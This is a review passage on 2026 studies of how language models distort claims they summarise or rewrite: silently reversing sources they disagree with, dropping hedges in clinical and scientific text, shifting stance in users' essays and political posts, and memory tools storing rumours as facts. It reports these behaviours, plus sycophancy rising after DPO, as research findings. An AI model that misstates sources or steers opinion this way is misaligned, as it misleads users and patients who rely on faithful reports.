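Across the 22 models, the average gap was about 31 points in the safety group, 17 in the capability group and close to zero in the subjective group. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only if it has a confident belief to put in its place. But the researchers themselves decided which claims models would have firm views on, and some of those they classed as subjective are odd choices, such as claims about the Armenian genocide, which a model presumably doesn't regard as an open question. Claude faithfully reported 98.4% of the opposing documents in this group, so it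 must have reported nearly all of the historical claims as written. This suggests that a confident belief isn't enough to cause an override, though it may be necessary.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that a model's certainty made little difference. When a single passage contradicted what a model had learned in training, four of five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time, even for the facts they were most certain of.

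### Reasoning before answering

Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step about the document's claim before summarising it. The gap grew for 17 of the 22 models, including Llama 70B, where it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But silent reversals became less common in several of the models that had made many of them. On opposing safety documents, the rate fell from 27.5% to 14.0% for Llama 70B, from 14.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4o, and from 46.9% to 22.3% for the earlier Tulu 3 70B version. A larger share of Llama 70B's failures were hedges and open corrections, which a reader can notice.

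Claude's gap hardly changed, but its faithfulness fell sharply on both versions, to 10.3% on opposing documents and 42.4% on confirming ones. In 65% of its reasoning about opposing documents, it described the text as misinformation, fabricated or otherwise untrustworthy, rising to 97% for documents containing stereotypes. This description was in one sense accurate, because the documents are templates that describe no real study. Claude's failures on true claims suggest that it was reacting to the template as well as the claim.

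A person monitoring the reasoning would often see why Claude departed from the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was harder to catch. In 13.4% of cases, its reasoning discussed things like the document's structure or style, and the summary then changed the claim without mentioning it. Models almost never reasoned towards a faithful summary and then wrote an unfaithful one.

### Real posts, and the judge's rules

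To check whether the effect extended beyond the templates, Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 health misinformation posts from Reddit, which averaged 38 words. The judge marked between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries as unfaithful. Silent reversal almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 outputs. Instead, each model hedged in 23% to 34% of its direct summaries. They suggest that models soften these claims instead of reversing them because informal posts assert claims less forcefully than the templates do.

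The failure rates depend heavily on the marking rules. These count wording such as "according to the document" as hedging, and so as unfaithful, even though it is an ordinary way to report what someone else said. A summary saying that a Reddit user claims garlic cures infections is arguably more accurate than one that states it as a finding. The rules are also inconsistent, because their example of an acceptable disclaimer begins with "The study claims". If hedging counted as acceptable, the seven models' failure rates would fall to between 5% and 19%.

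The researchers describe the original rates as a lower bound on how often models override real posts because of their content. This doesn't follow, because they had no matching set of true posts, and models may well hedge those too.

Reasoning first increased unfaithfulness on the templates, but here it reduced unfaithfulness in all seven models, from 40.9% to 30.5% on average. Reasoning therefore doesn't generally make summaries less faithful, and the size of the gap on the templates is a poor guide to everyday use. Zahraei and colleagues say that the controlled results are not an estimate for deployed systems.

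The effect persisted on the templates when the task changed. The average gap in the safety group was 30.6 points when the 19 open-weight model versions answered a question about the document's conclusion. It was 33.0 when they chose whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, a format that leaves little room for wording to affect the score. When the task was to copy out the conclusion, most open models had small gaps, but Claude's was 45.4, its largest. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on these tasks but excluded them because their outputs were empty or unusable.

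Another possible weakness is that a single model produced all the labels. This judge did not see which version of a document it was scoring, but it could often have inferred this from the claim. Sun and colleagues showed that a judge's own knowledge can bias its scores, and a judge that penalised false statements would make the gap look larger. A check by hand found no sign of this: five people labelled 100 outputs, and their majority verdict on faithfulness matched the judge's every time. Zahraei and colleagues note that this sample is small and came from one model, so it can't represent all the ways models failed.

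### Two ways of training an assistant

The researchers compared versions of the same model saved at different points in post-training to find where the gap comes from. This is possible only with open models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training and that their developers have not published the full details. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes its whole procedure, which starts from a Llama 3.1 model trained only to predict text.

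The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect requests together with good answers, about 940,000 of them for Tulu 3, which people or strong models such as GPT-4o had written. They then adjust the weights so that the model gives each word of the answer a higher probability. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, training reduces

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

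This stage uses the same next-word prediction as before, but on examples of an assistant's replies. The model learns to imitate good answers without any direct comparison between good and bad ones.

The second stage, preference optimisation, adds that comparison. For each request, the Tulu 3 team collected answers from four models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the team averaged the ratings. The best answer became the "chosen" one, $y_c$, and a randomly picked lower-scoring answer became the "rejected" one, $y_r$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the weights to reduce

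$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the stage began. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both fractions are 1 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 1$, then $\sigma$ gives 0.8. (Tulu 3 also divides each term by the length of the answer, so that long answers don't gain an advantage.)

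The formula contains only the two answers and which one was chosen, not the reason for the choice. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, politer or more cautious, the model can learn those habits too. Training can also succeed mainly by making the rejected answer less likely. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) cites earlier work in which this effect often dominated.

A third stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

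### The gap at each stage

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In all four models the gap at least doubled during DPO, and the last stage changed it by no more than about four points. For Tulu 3 70B the gap grew more than sevenfold during DPO, partly because it started small. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the training themselves, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added another 12.1. They therefore describe DPO as the stage that adds most to the gap, but not its only cause.

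They also say that DPO changes the main failure from visible hedging to silent reversal, but in their results for Tulu 3 70B, reversal was already more common before DPO. On opposing safety documents, the model silently reversed 6.2% and hedged 2.3% after SFT. After DPO, reversals rose to 46.9% and hedges to 4.9%.

A second method allowed a comparison with the base model, before any post-training. The researchers sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final OLMo 3 7B, then measured how probable each summary was under earlier versions. All versions generally favoured the faithful summaries. For safety documents, this preference was weaker in the final model than in the base model, and it dipped most after DPO. For the other groups, it was stronger in the final model.

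Studies of ordinary facts only partly support an effect of post-training. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared text predictors with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. The tuned models were much less likely to follow a short false statement, but the difference nearly vanished when the false claim came in a coherent passage, which both versions followed at least 88% of the time. FaithConflict's documents are also coherent passages, so its larger effect must be due to something about the claims or the task.

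### Is safety training the cause?

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of objectionable sources. Suppose a document says that a vaccine causes autism, and one summary reports this while the other says the study found no link. A rater who prefers "harmless and helpful" answers will reject the faithful summary, and DPO then makes similar summaries less likely.

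The Tulu 3 ratings fit this account poorly, since harmlessness wasn't one of the four criteria. Truthfulness was one of them, so a rater could mark down a summary for repeating a false claim, even a harmless one. Tulu 3 adapted its method from an earlier dataset, UltraFeedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reproduces one of that dataset's instructions, which asks a model to be faithful to "factual knowledge as well as given contexts". When the source contains a false claim, a model can be faithful to both only by reporting the claim and noting that it is false.

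Tulu 3's test scores also suggest that safety training did not widen the gap. During DPO, the stage that widened it most, the 70B model's average on six safety tests fell from 94.4 to 89.0. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose from 55.7 to 67.9. The 8B model's scores changed in the same directions.

OLMo 3 is a further difficulty because neither people nor models judged some of its preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that many of them rest on the principle that a clear difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. It also found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of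 sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says, more than doubled after DPO. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate more than training on pairs that GPT had judged. Sycophancy is a different fault from overriding a source, but the result shows that DPO can strengthen a behaviour that nobody set out to reward. OLMo's gap could have arisen in the same way.

Zahraei and colleagues ran the most direct test of the safety explanation. They used a model to find every training example in which the assistant refused, warned or moderated, and replaced those examples with extra copies of the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same. They then repeated both SFT and DPO.

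| Gap in percentage points | Safety | Capability | Subjective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data cut the overall gap after DPO by only 1.6 points, but the researchers note that this average combines two opposite effects. In the table, the gap fell by 7.5 points for safety documents and rose by 4.2 for facts and mathematics. The researchers suggest that with less safety training the model relied more on its own knowledge.

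Even so, calling safety data "a primary driver" in the safety group is too strong. About four fifths of that group's gap remained without the safety data, and DPO still added 18.0 points to it, compared with 23.3 with them. The filter did remove a great deal of safety data, since the model's average score on safety tests after DPO fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Some relevant examples could have got past it, but they would have to be very influential to explain the remaining gap. The table gives no range across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

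Zahraei and colleagues also tested Tulu 3's reward model, a separate model trained on preference data to score answers. They gave it pairs of answers written from fixed templates, one faithful to the document and one not. It scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of safety pairs and 97.4% of subjective pairs. The reward model therefore didn't generally favour overriding the source, which, as they acknowledge, rules out the simplest version of their explanation. They argue instead that the reward for faithfulness was weakest where models overrode sources most.

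That holds for the broad groups but not for the separate categories. The reward model chose the faithful answer least often for plain factual errors such as the Sun orbiting the Earth (23.1% of pairs), compared with 93.9% for direct social bias. The final Tulu 3 8B showed the opposite pattern, faithfully reporting 67.3% of the false factual claims but only 50.0% of the stereotypes. When the researchers replaced the templates with real model outputs, the reward model showed no significant preference on safety documents. They think it was rewarding the fluent writing of the unfaithful answers.

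The evidence that post-training widens the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that safety data are the main reason. Zahraei and colleagues caution that they haven't separated the effect of DPO from that of the preference data, since another algorithm might have learned the same behaviour from the same data. In a further run, they rebuilt the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries, which halved the gap. This shows that preference data can change the behaviour, but not that the original pairs caused it.

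## Do hedges and attributions survive a rewrite?

When models summarised documents they had reason to reject, one common failure was to add doubt. Models also do the opposite and drop hedges and attributions, as in two of the rewrites of the bridge sentence. A check for wrong facts misses these omissions, because every name, number and date can stay correct.

A news report might say, "In a small 2019 trial, some patients who took the drug slept longer, and the researchers said it may reduce anxiety." A rewrite can make these claims sound better established in several ways.

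| What changes | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "May" becomes a plain statement | The researchers said the drug reduces anxiety. |
| The attribution disappears | The drug may reduce anxiety. |
| "Some" disappears | Patients who took the drug slept longer. |
| A past finding becomes a general rule | The drug helps people sleep longer. |

Turning a specific finding into a general rule is the easiest of these changes to miss, because no single word is wrong. For example, a trial's finding about certain patients in 2019 becomes a claim about anyone who takes the drug. Peters and Chin-Yee examine this kind of broadening in chatbots' summaries in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*.

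People overstate claims too. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, cite earlier research in which press releases, news stories and social media posts overstated around 30% of scientific findings. They also measure how often language models change the certainty of a text when rewriting it.

### Measuring certainty

If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change in a rewrite is

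$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

A positive $\delta$ means the rewrite sounds more certain. The main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ isn't zero.

Scoring each text's certainty separately doesn't work well, because older classifiers gave high scores to almost everything and couldn't distinguish moderately certain sentences from very certain ones. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the source and the rewrite directly. The texts were labelled "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which was the original, and the judge chose from five options between "Clearly A" and "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, once in each order. If one verdict favoured the source and the other favoured the rewrite, the pair counted as unchanged.

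To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed with each other only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so how certain a text sounds depends partly on the reader. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, while a single person's verdicts correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge is therefore a better guide than one randomly chosen reader, but still a rough one. If it sometimes reports a slight difference where there is none, it will also inflate the total amount of distortion, so the balance between increases and decreases is probably more trustworthy than the total.

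### Scientific findings and X-ray reports

Five models rewrote 397 sentences stating scientific findings, once as a plain paraphrase and once as if for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, as a paraphrase and in simple language for a patient. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. In one of them, a radiologist gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause, without the hedge.

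The first four columns of figures below give the share of sentences whose certainty changed. The last two give the number of increases for each decrease.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
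| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The study's headline figure, distortion in up to 75% of outputs, includes both increases and decreases in certainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote news versions, 49.6% of the sentences became more certain and 25.2% became less certain. Llama changed the X-ray sentences more often than any other model, but mostly made them less certain.

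Loose rewriting tends to make very tentative sentences firmer and very firm ones more tentative, because neither has much room to move the other way. Belem and colleagues checked for this by comparing equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sources. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the tentative scientific sentences, whereas the five models weakened 20% to 50% of the firm ones. The models therefore do move sentences towards the middle, but most also tend to make them firmer overall. Claude Haiku and Gemini even strengthened about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already confident.

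Models seem to follow the conventions of news writing when they rewrite text as news. Claude Haiku and Gemini replaced "we find" with openings such as "Scientists have" and used stronger verbs, such as "discovered". These rewrites added an attribution but removed a hedge, so a source, named or unnamed, is weak evidence that a claim is still stated with its original certainty. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "we find" and changed fewer sentences.

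Convention can't be the whole explanation, since the plain paraphrases also changed. The same judge compared the scientific findings with news texts that people had written about them, and found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of cases, about half the rate for the most faithful model. The comparison is imperfect because the human writers had other aims and more context than a single sentence, but it suggests that the models weren't just reproducing the average journalist's habits.

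### Larger models

The five models above include several small, cheap ones. For two of the tasks, Belem and colleagues also tested larger members of three families. Subtracting the increases from the totals gives the decreases:

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
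| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

None of the larger models came close to preserving the certainty of claims, but they didn't always make claims stronger. On news stories, GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. Larger Claude models strengthened steadily fewer findings than smaller ones but weakened about as many. Gemini's larger model strengthened as many findings as its smaller one. On the X-ray sentences, size made no consistent difference, and Claude Sonnet was the only one of the eight models that weakened more sentences than it strengthened.

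A GPT model judged the GPT models here and could have favoured them, but one of the older classifiers ranked the three in the same order, which makes bias less of a worry.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A text often goes through more than one rewrite, for instance when an assistant condenses notes it has already condensed. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

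With scientific findings, the shares of sentences that had become more certain and less certain both jumped in the first paraphrase and then levelled off. With X-ray sentences, the share that had become more certain kept rising, by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth, depending on the model. Claude Haiku's went from 20% to 40%. The share that had become less certain stayed flat, and was below 15% for every model except Llama.

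Part of the reason may be that the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific ones. A sentence with three hedges can lose one at each pass. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it. Scientific sentences that had already become firmer could have kept getting firmer during the plateau, because the measure counts how many sentences differ from the original and ignores how much they differ.

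Whole documents gave lower rates. When the same five models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, between 15.0% and 24.8% of the surviving claims changed in certainty. For full X-ray findings, the range was 2.0% to 5.0%. Part of the drop must come from the choice of material, since half of the single X-ray sentences were chosen for their hedges, whereas a full report contains many plain observations. Changes in the abstracts leaned much more strongly towards greater certainty, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for each decrease. These figures depend on the judge matching each claim with its counterpart in the output, a step nobody has yet checked against human readers.

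### Diagnoses that become definite

For a doctor, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models keep this distinction in whole clinical documents. They collected 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used a rule-based program to find 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the phrase that qualifies it. Each phrase belonged to one of five levels:

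| Level | Typical phrases |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | no, without, negative for |
| Probably present | likely, suggests, suspicious for |
| Possibly present | possible, may, cannot exclude |
| Indeterminate | unclear, equivocal |
| Not asserted, only to be checked | rule out, workup for, a question mark |

Three models then wrote a short summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. A second prompt for each task included instructions to preserve hedged statements and add nothing.

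| Model and task | Findings that appear in the output | Of those, at the original level | Of those, stated as definite | At the original level with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55% | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% | 34% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50% | 46% | 38% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
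| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53% | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% | 38% | 43% | 48% |

Without the extra instruction, every model changed the level of certainty in more than half of the findings it mentioned. In the large majority of the changes that Du and colleagues classified, the models dropped the qualifying phrase entirely. They weakened the qualification without removing it in only 4% to 6% of the findings mentioned, and added doubt in 1% to 2%.

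Omissions matter here, as they did for wrong names. Of every 100 findings in the source, Claude Haiku's patient versions left out about 67, stated 15 as definite and kept 11 at their original level of certainty. Some findings counted as missing may have been present in other words, because the program looked for the same term or a recognised medical synonym, and a good plain-language version avoids medical terms.

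The rates for lost hedges are hard to interpret because 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs (35%) are "certainly absent" findings, such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge. If a model dropped the "no", it reversed the finding, which is a different and worse error than overconfidence. If the program just failed to find the "no" in a reworded sentence, the model made no error. The main results combine negations and hedges, so we can't tell from them how often "possible" became "definite". The levels also depend on small differences in wording, since "concerning for" counts as probable and "concern for" as not asserted.

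Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the pairs and found only 82% of them correct. The four outcomes that the researchers define also cover only 84% of the findings mentioned in Claude Haiku's patient versions and 92% of those in its summaries.

Belem and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences it simplified for patients. In the present study, it failed to keep the certainty level of 66% of the findings in a similar task. The earlier test used single sentences, many without a hedge, and a judge that compared overall impressions. The present study used long documents chosen for their range of uncertainty and marked each finding by its phrase. Neither figure is the rate at which the model misleads patients, but in both studies it often lost certainty markers and strengthened claims more often than it weakened them.

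### Edits to people's own drafts

Someone who asks a model to improve their own draft can read the result and object, whereas the person who wrote a patient's record isn't there to check a rewrite. The edits can still change what the writer meant. They may alter a stated fact, the writer's position, or only the style, and different studies have measured different kinds of change.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars with language models' revisions of the same drafts. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the drafts, usually with the same comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model.

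In one of the model edits, Claude was asked to correct a student's grammar. The student had written that, because the perks didn't outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude kept the conclusion but removed "perhaps", and it reversed the reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

Another essay began with friends of the writer's roommate swerving into a tree on a "windy and slippery road". It then listed things that can affect any driver, such as tiredness, distraction and perhaps alcohol. In GPT-5 mini's general revision, the road was "icy", and impaired judgment and a lapse of attention had caused the crash. The draft had mentioned such factors only as general possibilities, not as causes of this crash.

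The stance of this essay also changed. In the draft, the student was wary of self-driving cars but saw some benefits. The model rewrote it to support "continued development and careful integration", whereas the student's own revision argued that society should not popularise the cars.

GPT-5 mini's grammar-only edit of the same draft was much milder. It kept the writer's refusal to buy a self-driving car but added hedges to some of the claimed benefits. For example, the draft said that self-driving cars "would be electric", and the edit said "if self-driving cars are electric". This change arguably made the draft more accurate, but it was not a grammar correction.

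These are examples the researchers selected, so they don't show how often facts or conclusions change. The measurements across all 86 essays are of a different kind.

### What embedding distance can show

Abdulhai and colleagues compared whole essays by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision measures how much the text changed. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further, all in roughly the same direction, into an area that contained none of the human essays.

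The paper reports large shifts even for "minimal" edits, but the instruction for these was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a full rewrite. Requests to correct grammar had a much smaller effect. With one embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini had average shifts of 0.039 and 0.051, while their "minimal" rewrites had shifts of 0.24 to 0.35.

The shift for grammar edits was also larger when the model received the expert's comments. Measured with another embedding model, it was about 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini without the comments, and 0.033 and 0.042 with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that was also asked to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. Some of the content changes in the "grammar" edits may be attempts to follow the expert's advice.

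Embedding distance is good evidence that the models' edits resemble each other more than people's edits do, but it can't show whether an edit preserved a claim. Replacing every pronoun and adding formal connecting phrases can change a text's embedding a lot without changing what the text asserts, while deleting one "perhaps" changes the claim but hardly changes the embedding. In general revisions of the essays, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, which alone would produce a large shared shift in the embeddings.

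In the clinical study, Du and colleagues scored all their outputs with BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words. Every combination of model, task and prompt scored around 82%, even though the share of findings that kept their original level ranged from 34% to 63%.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays in which GPT-4o mini generated much of the text were 68.9% more likely to be neutral than essays by people without a model. The experiment measured stance directly, but it didn't test rewriting, because much of the text was the model's own. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model, and people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would account for some of the difference.

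### Rewritten political posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tests stance more directly. The researchers asked nine models to improve short Twitter posts on subjects such as abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The paper opens with an imagined example in which a user's remark that AI "might be a useful tool" for teaching becomes "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The rewrite drops the hedge, which makes the user's existing support for AI sound much stronger.

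They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with a group of five classifiers, which sorted human posts correctly about 87% of the time. The bias in one rewrite is the new score minus the old one. For each topic they used equal numbers of posts for and against where they could, so that if a model made every post more emphatic, the changes in the two groups would largely cancel out. A shift that remains in the average means that the rewrites moved posts towards one side overall.

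Most combinations of model and topic had such a shift. Gemma 3 12B, the model the paper examines most closely, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. In their summary of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that several models favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against others including the death penalty. The main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides, on the grounds that users wouldn't post them, but including them gave similar results.

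This is evidence about stance, which doesn't show whether the models changed any facts, and it may partly reflect style. The classifiers score a post by how closely its embedding resembles those of typical posts for and against. If people who attack feminism tend to write more crudely than people who defend it, polishing an attack could make it look more favourable without changing its argument. One of the three requests was to make the post "more engaging", which could easily lead a model to change the tone. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, and the scores moved as expected. This shows that the classifiers pick up stance, but it doesn't rule out that they pick up style too. The researchers recommend adding human raters.

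The paper then asks what small shifts could do in a social network. In its model, each person's opinion at every step is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight $\lambda$, and their contacts' opinions as they appear after AI editing. If editing keeps a fraction $m$ of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed position, then under some simplifying assumptions the final shift in average opinion is

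$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{the shift from a single round of editing}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$, the factor is 1.9, so the network nearly doubles the bias. In simulations on real networks, with edits like Gemma's, the largest factor was 8.9. Both factors come from the model, and nobody has observed such a shift on a real platform.

### Why hedges disappear

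Losing a hedge seems to be largely a separate problem from overriding a fact. Parametric knowledge explains why models restore true names, so it might also lead them to strengthen claims they take to be true and weaken those they doubt. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models how far they supported each scientific claim, and found no meaningful link between the answers and the direction of the change (a correlation of about −0.1). In the political posts, the stance a model expressed when asked directly predicted the direction of its edits slightly better, with a correlation of 0.41. Atheism was an exception, as the models' answers favoured it but their edits went against it.

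Compression must account for some of the loss, because hedges are easy to cut. But the sentence paraphrases required no shortening and still changed often, and Belem and colleagues found that length didn't fully explain the effect when they compared outputs of matched length. In the clinical documents, summaries kept the original level of certainty more often than patient versions did. The pattern was reversed for wrong names, where summaries did worse than paraphrases. Writing for patients isn't reliably harmful, since four of the five models changed fewer X-ray sentences when simplifying than when paraphrasing.

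A learned preference for confident prose has better support. Models normally pick each word with some randomness. When Belem and colleagues had them always pick the likeliest word, distortion increased by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty, so firmer wording is apparently the models' default. This default could come from pre-training text, which includes a lot of confident journalism, or from post-training. Earlier work that the paper cites found that models favoured expressions of certainty after training on human preferences, and that reward models gave lower scores to expressions of doubt. But that work used question answering, and nobody has compared how one model does this kind of rewriting before and after post-training. An assistant can also weaken claims, as GPT-5.4 mostly did with scientific findings in its news stories.

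Models may also treat a hedge as part of the wording, which a rewrite is supposed to change, rather than part of the content. The effects of different instructions fit this explanation. In scientific paraphrases, 26.7% of sentences became more certain under the basic prompt. Adding an instruction to keep the meaning reduced this only to 25.8%, and adding another against unsupported content reduced it to 24.6%. When the prompt also said to keep the certainty, the figure fell to 19.4%. Increases and decreases were then roughly in balance, but 40.1% of sentences still changed in certainty, compared with 50.6% under the basic prompt.

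It is less likely that the model doesn't understand hedges. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts containing 500 of their findings, with definitions of the five levels, and it named the right level for 78% of them. It was most accurate on findings that were certainly absent and least accurate on "possible" ones. Yet when it rewrote documents without a reminder, it kept the right level for only 39% to 46% of the findings it mentioned.

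## What happens to a claim that is rewritten and stored repeatedly?

Keeping every conversation word for word would soon fill an assistant's context, so memory products such as mem0 and LangMem have a language model extract what seems worth keeping and store it as short, standalone "facts". In a later conversation, the system looks up the relevant facts and adds them to the context. A person who doubts a summary can usually check the article, but the model often can't go back to the original conversation, so it can't recover a hedge or attribution that the stored fact left out.

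In an example from Kwon (2026), *FACTWASH*, a user remarks that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system's note reads "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". Because of this note, the system later gives Alice access she shouldn't have. Replacing "this morning" with a date is useful, since the phrase means nothing a week later, but the exact date also makes a rumour look like a staff record. Kwon presents this as a claim that survived but lost its epistemic standing. The quoted remark doesn't mention administrator status, though, so the system seems to have added that too.

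Kwon, an independent researcher, published three single-author papers on the problem in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from small, constructed scenarios, which can show that a failure happens but not how common it is in everyday use.

### How often notes lose their standing

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon classified the errors in notes that would mislead a later reader. Among 20 faulty notes from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. Among 29 faulty notes from business emails in the Enron archive, only 2 (7%) had. The other 27 email notes contained wrong, invented or wrongly inferred claims. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the note said that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics.

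These percentages are shares of the faulty notes, although Kwon's later paper describes them as shares of all notes. The 55% is an upper limit for conversations of this kind, because Kwon wrote the conversations to contain hearsay. Kwon was the only person to label the email notes, and a second pass over 40 of them matched the first on only 70%. The contrast between hearsay and email is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

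Kwon also gave an unmodified copy of mem0 ten hedged remarks. It stored eight notes, and a checker based mainly on word lists flagged five of them. "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a note that she was "promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", though the remark gave no date. The results vary from run to run, and one remark that produced a striking error in this run had produced no note in another.

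Some kinds of hedge survive better than others. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested Zep, a product that stores memories as a network of linked facts, with remarks about twelve people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it stored "rumor has it" claims that way in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the source from attributed claims in all 12.

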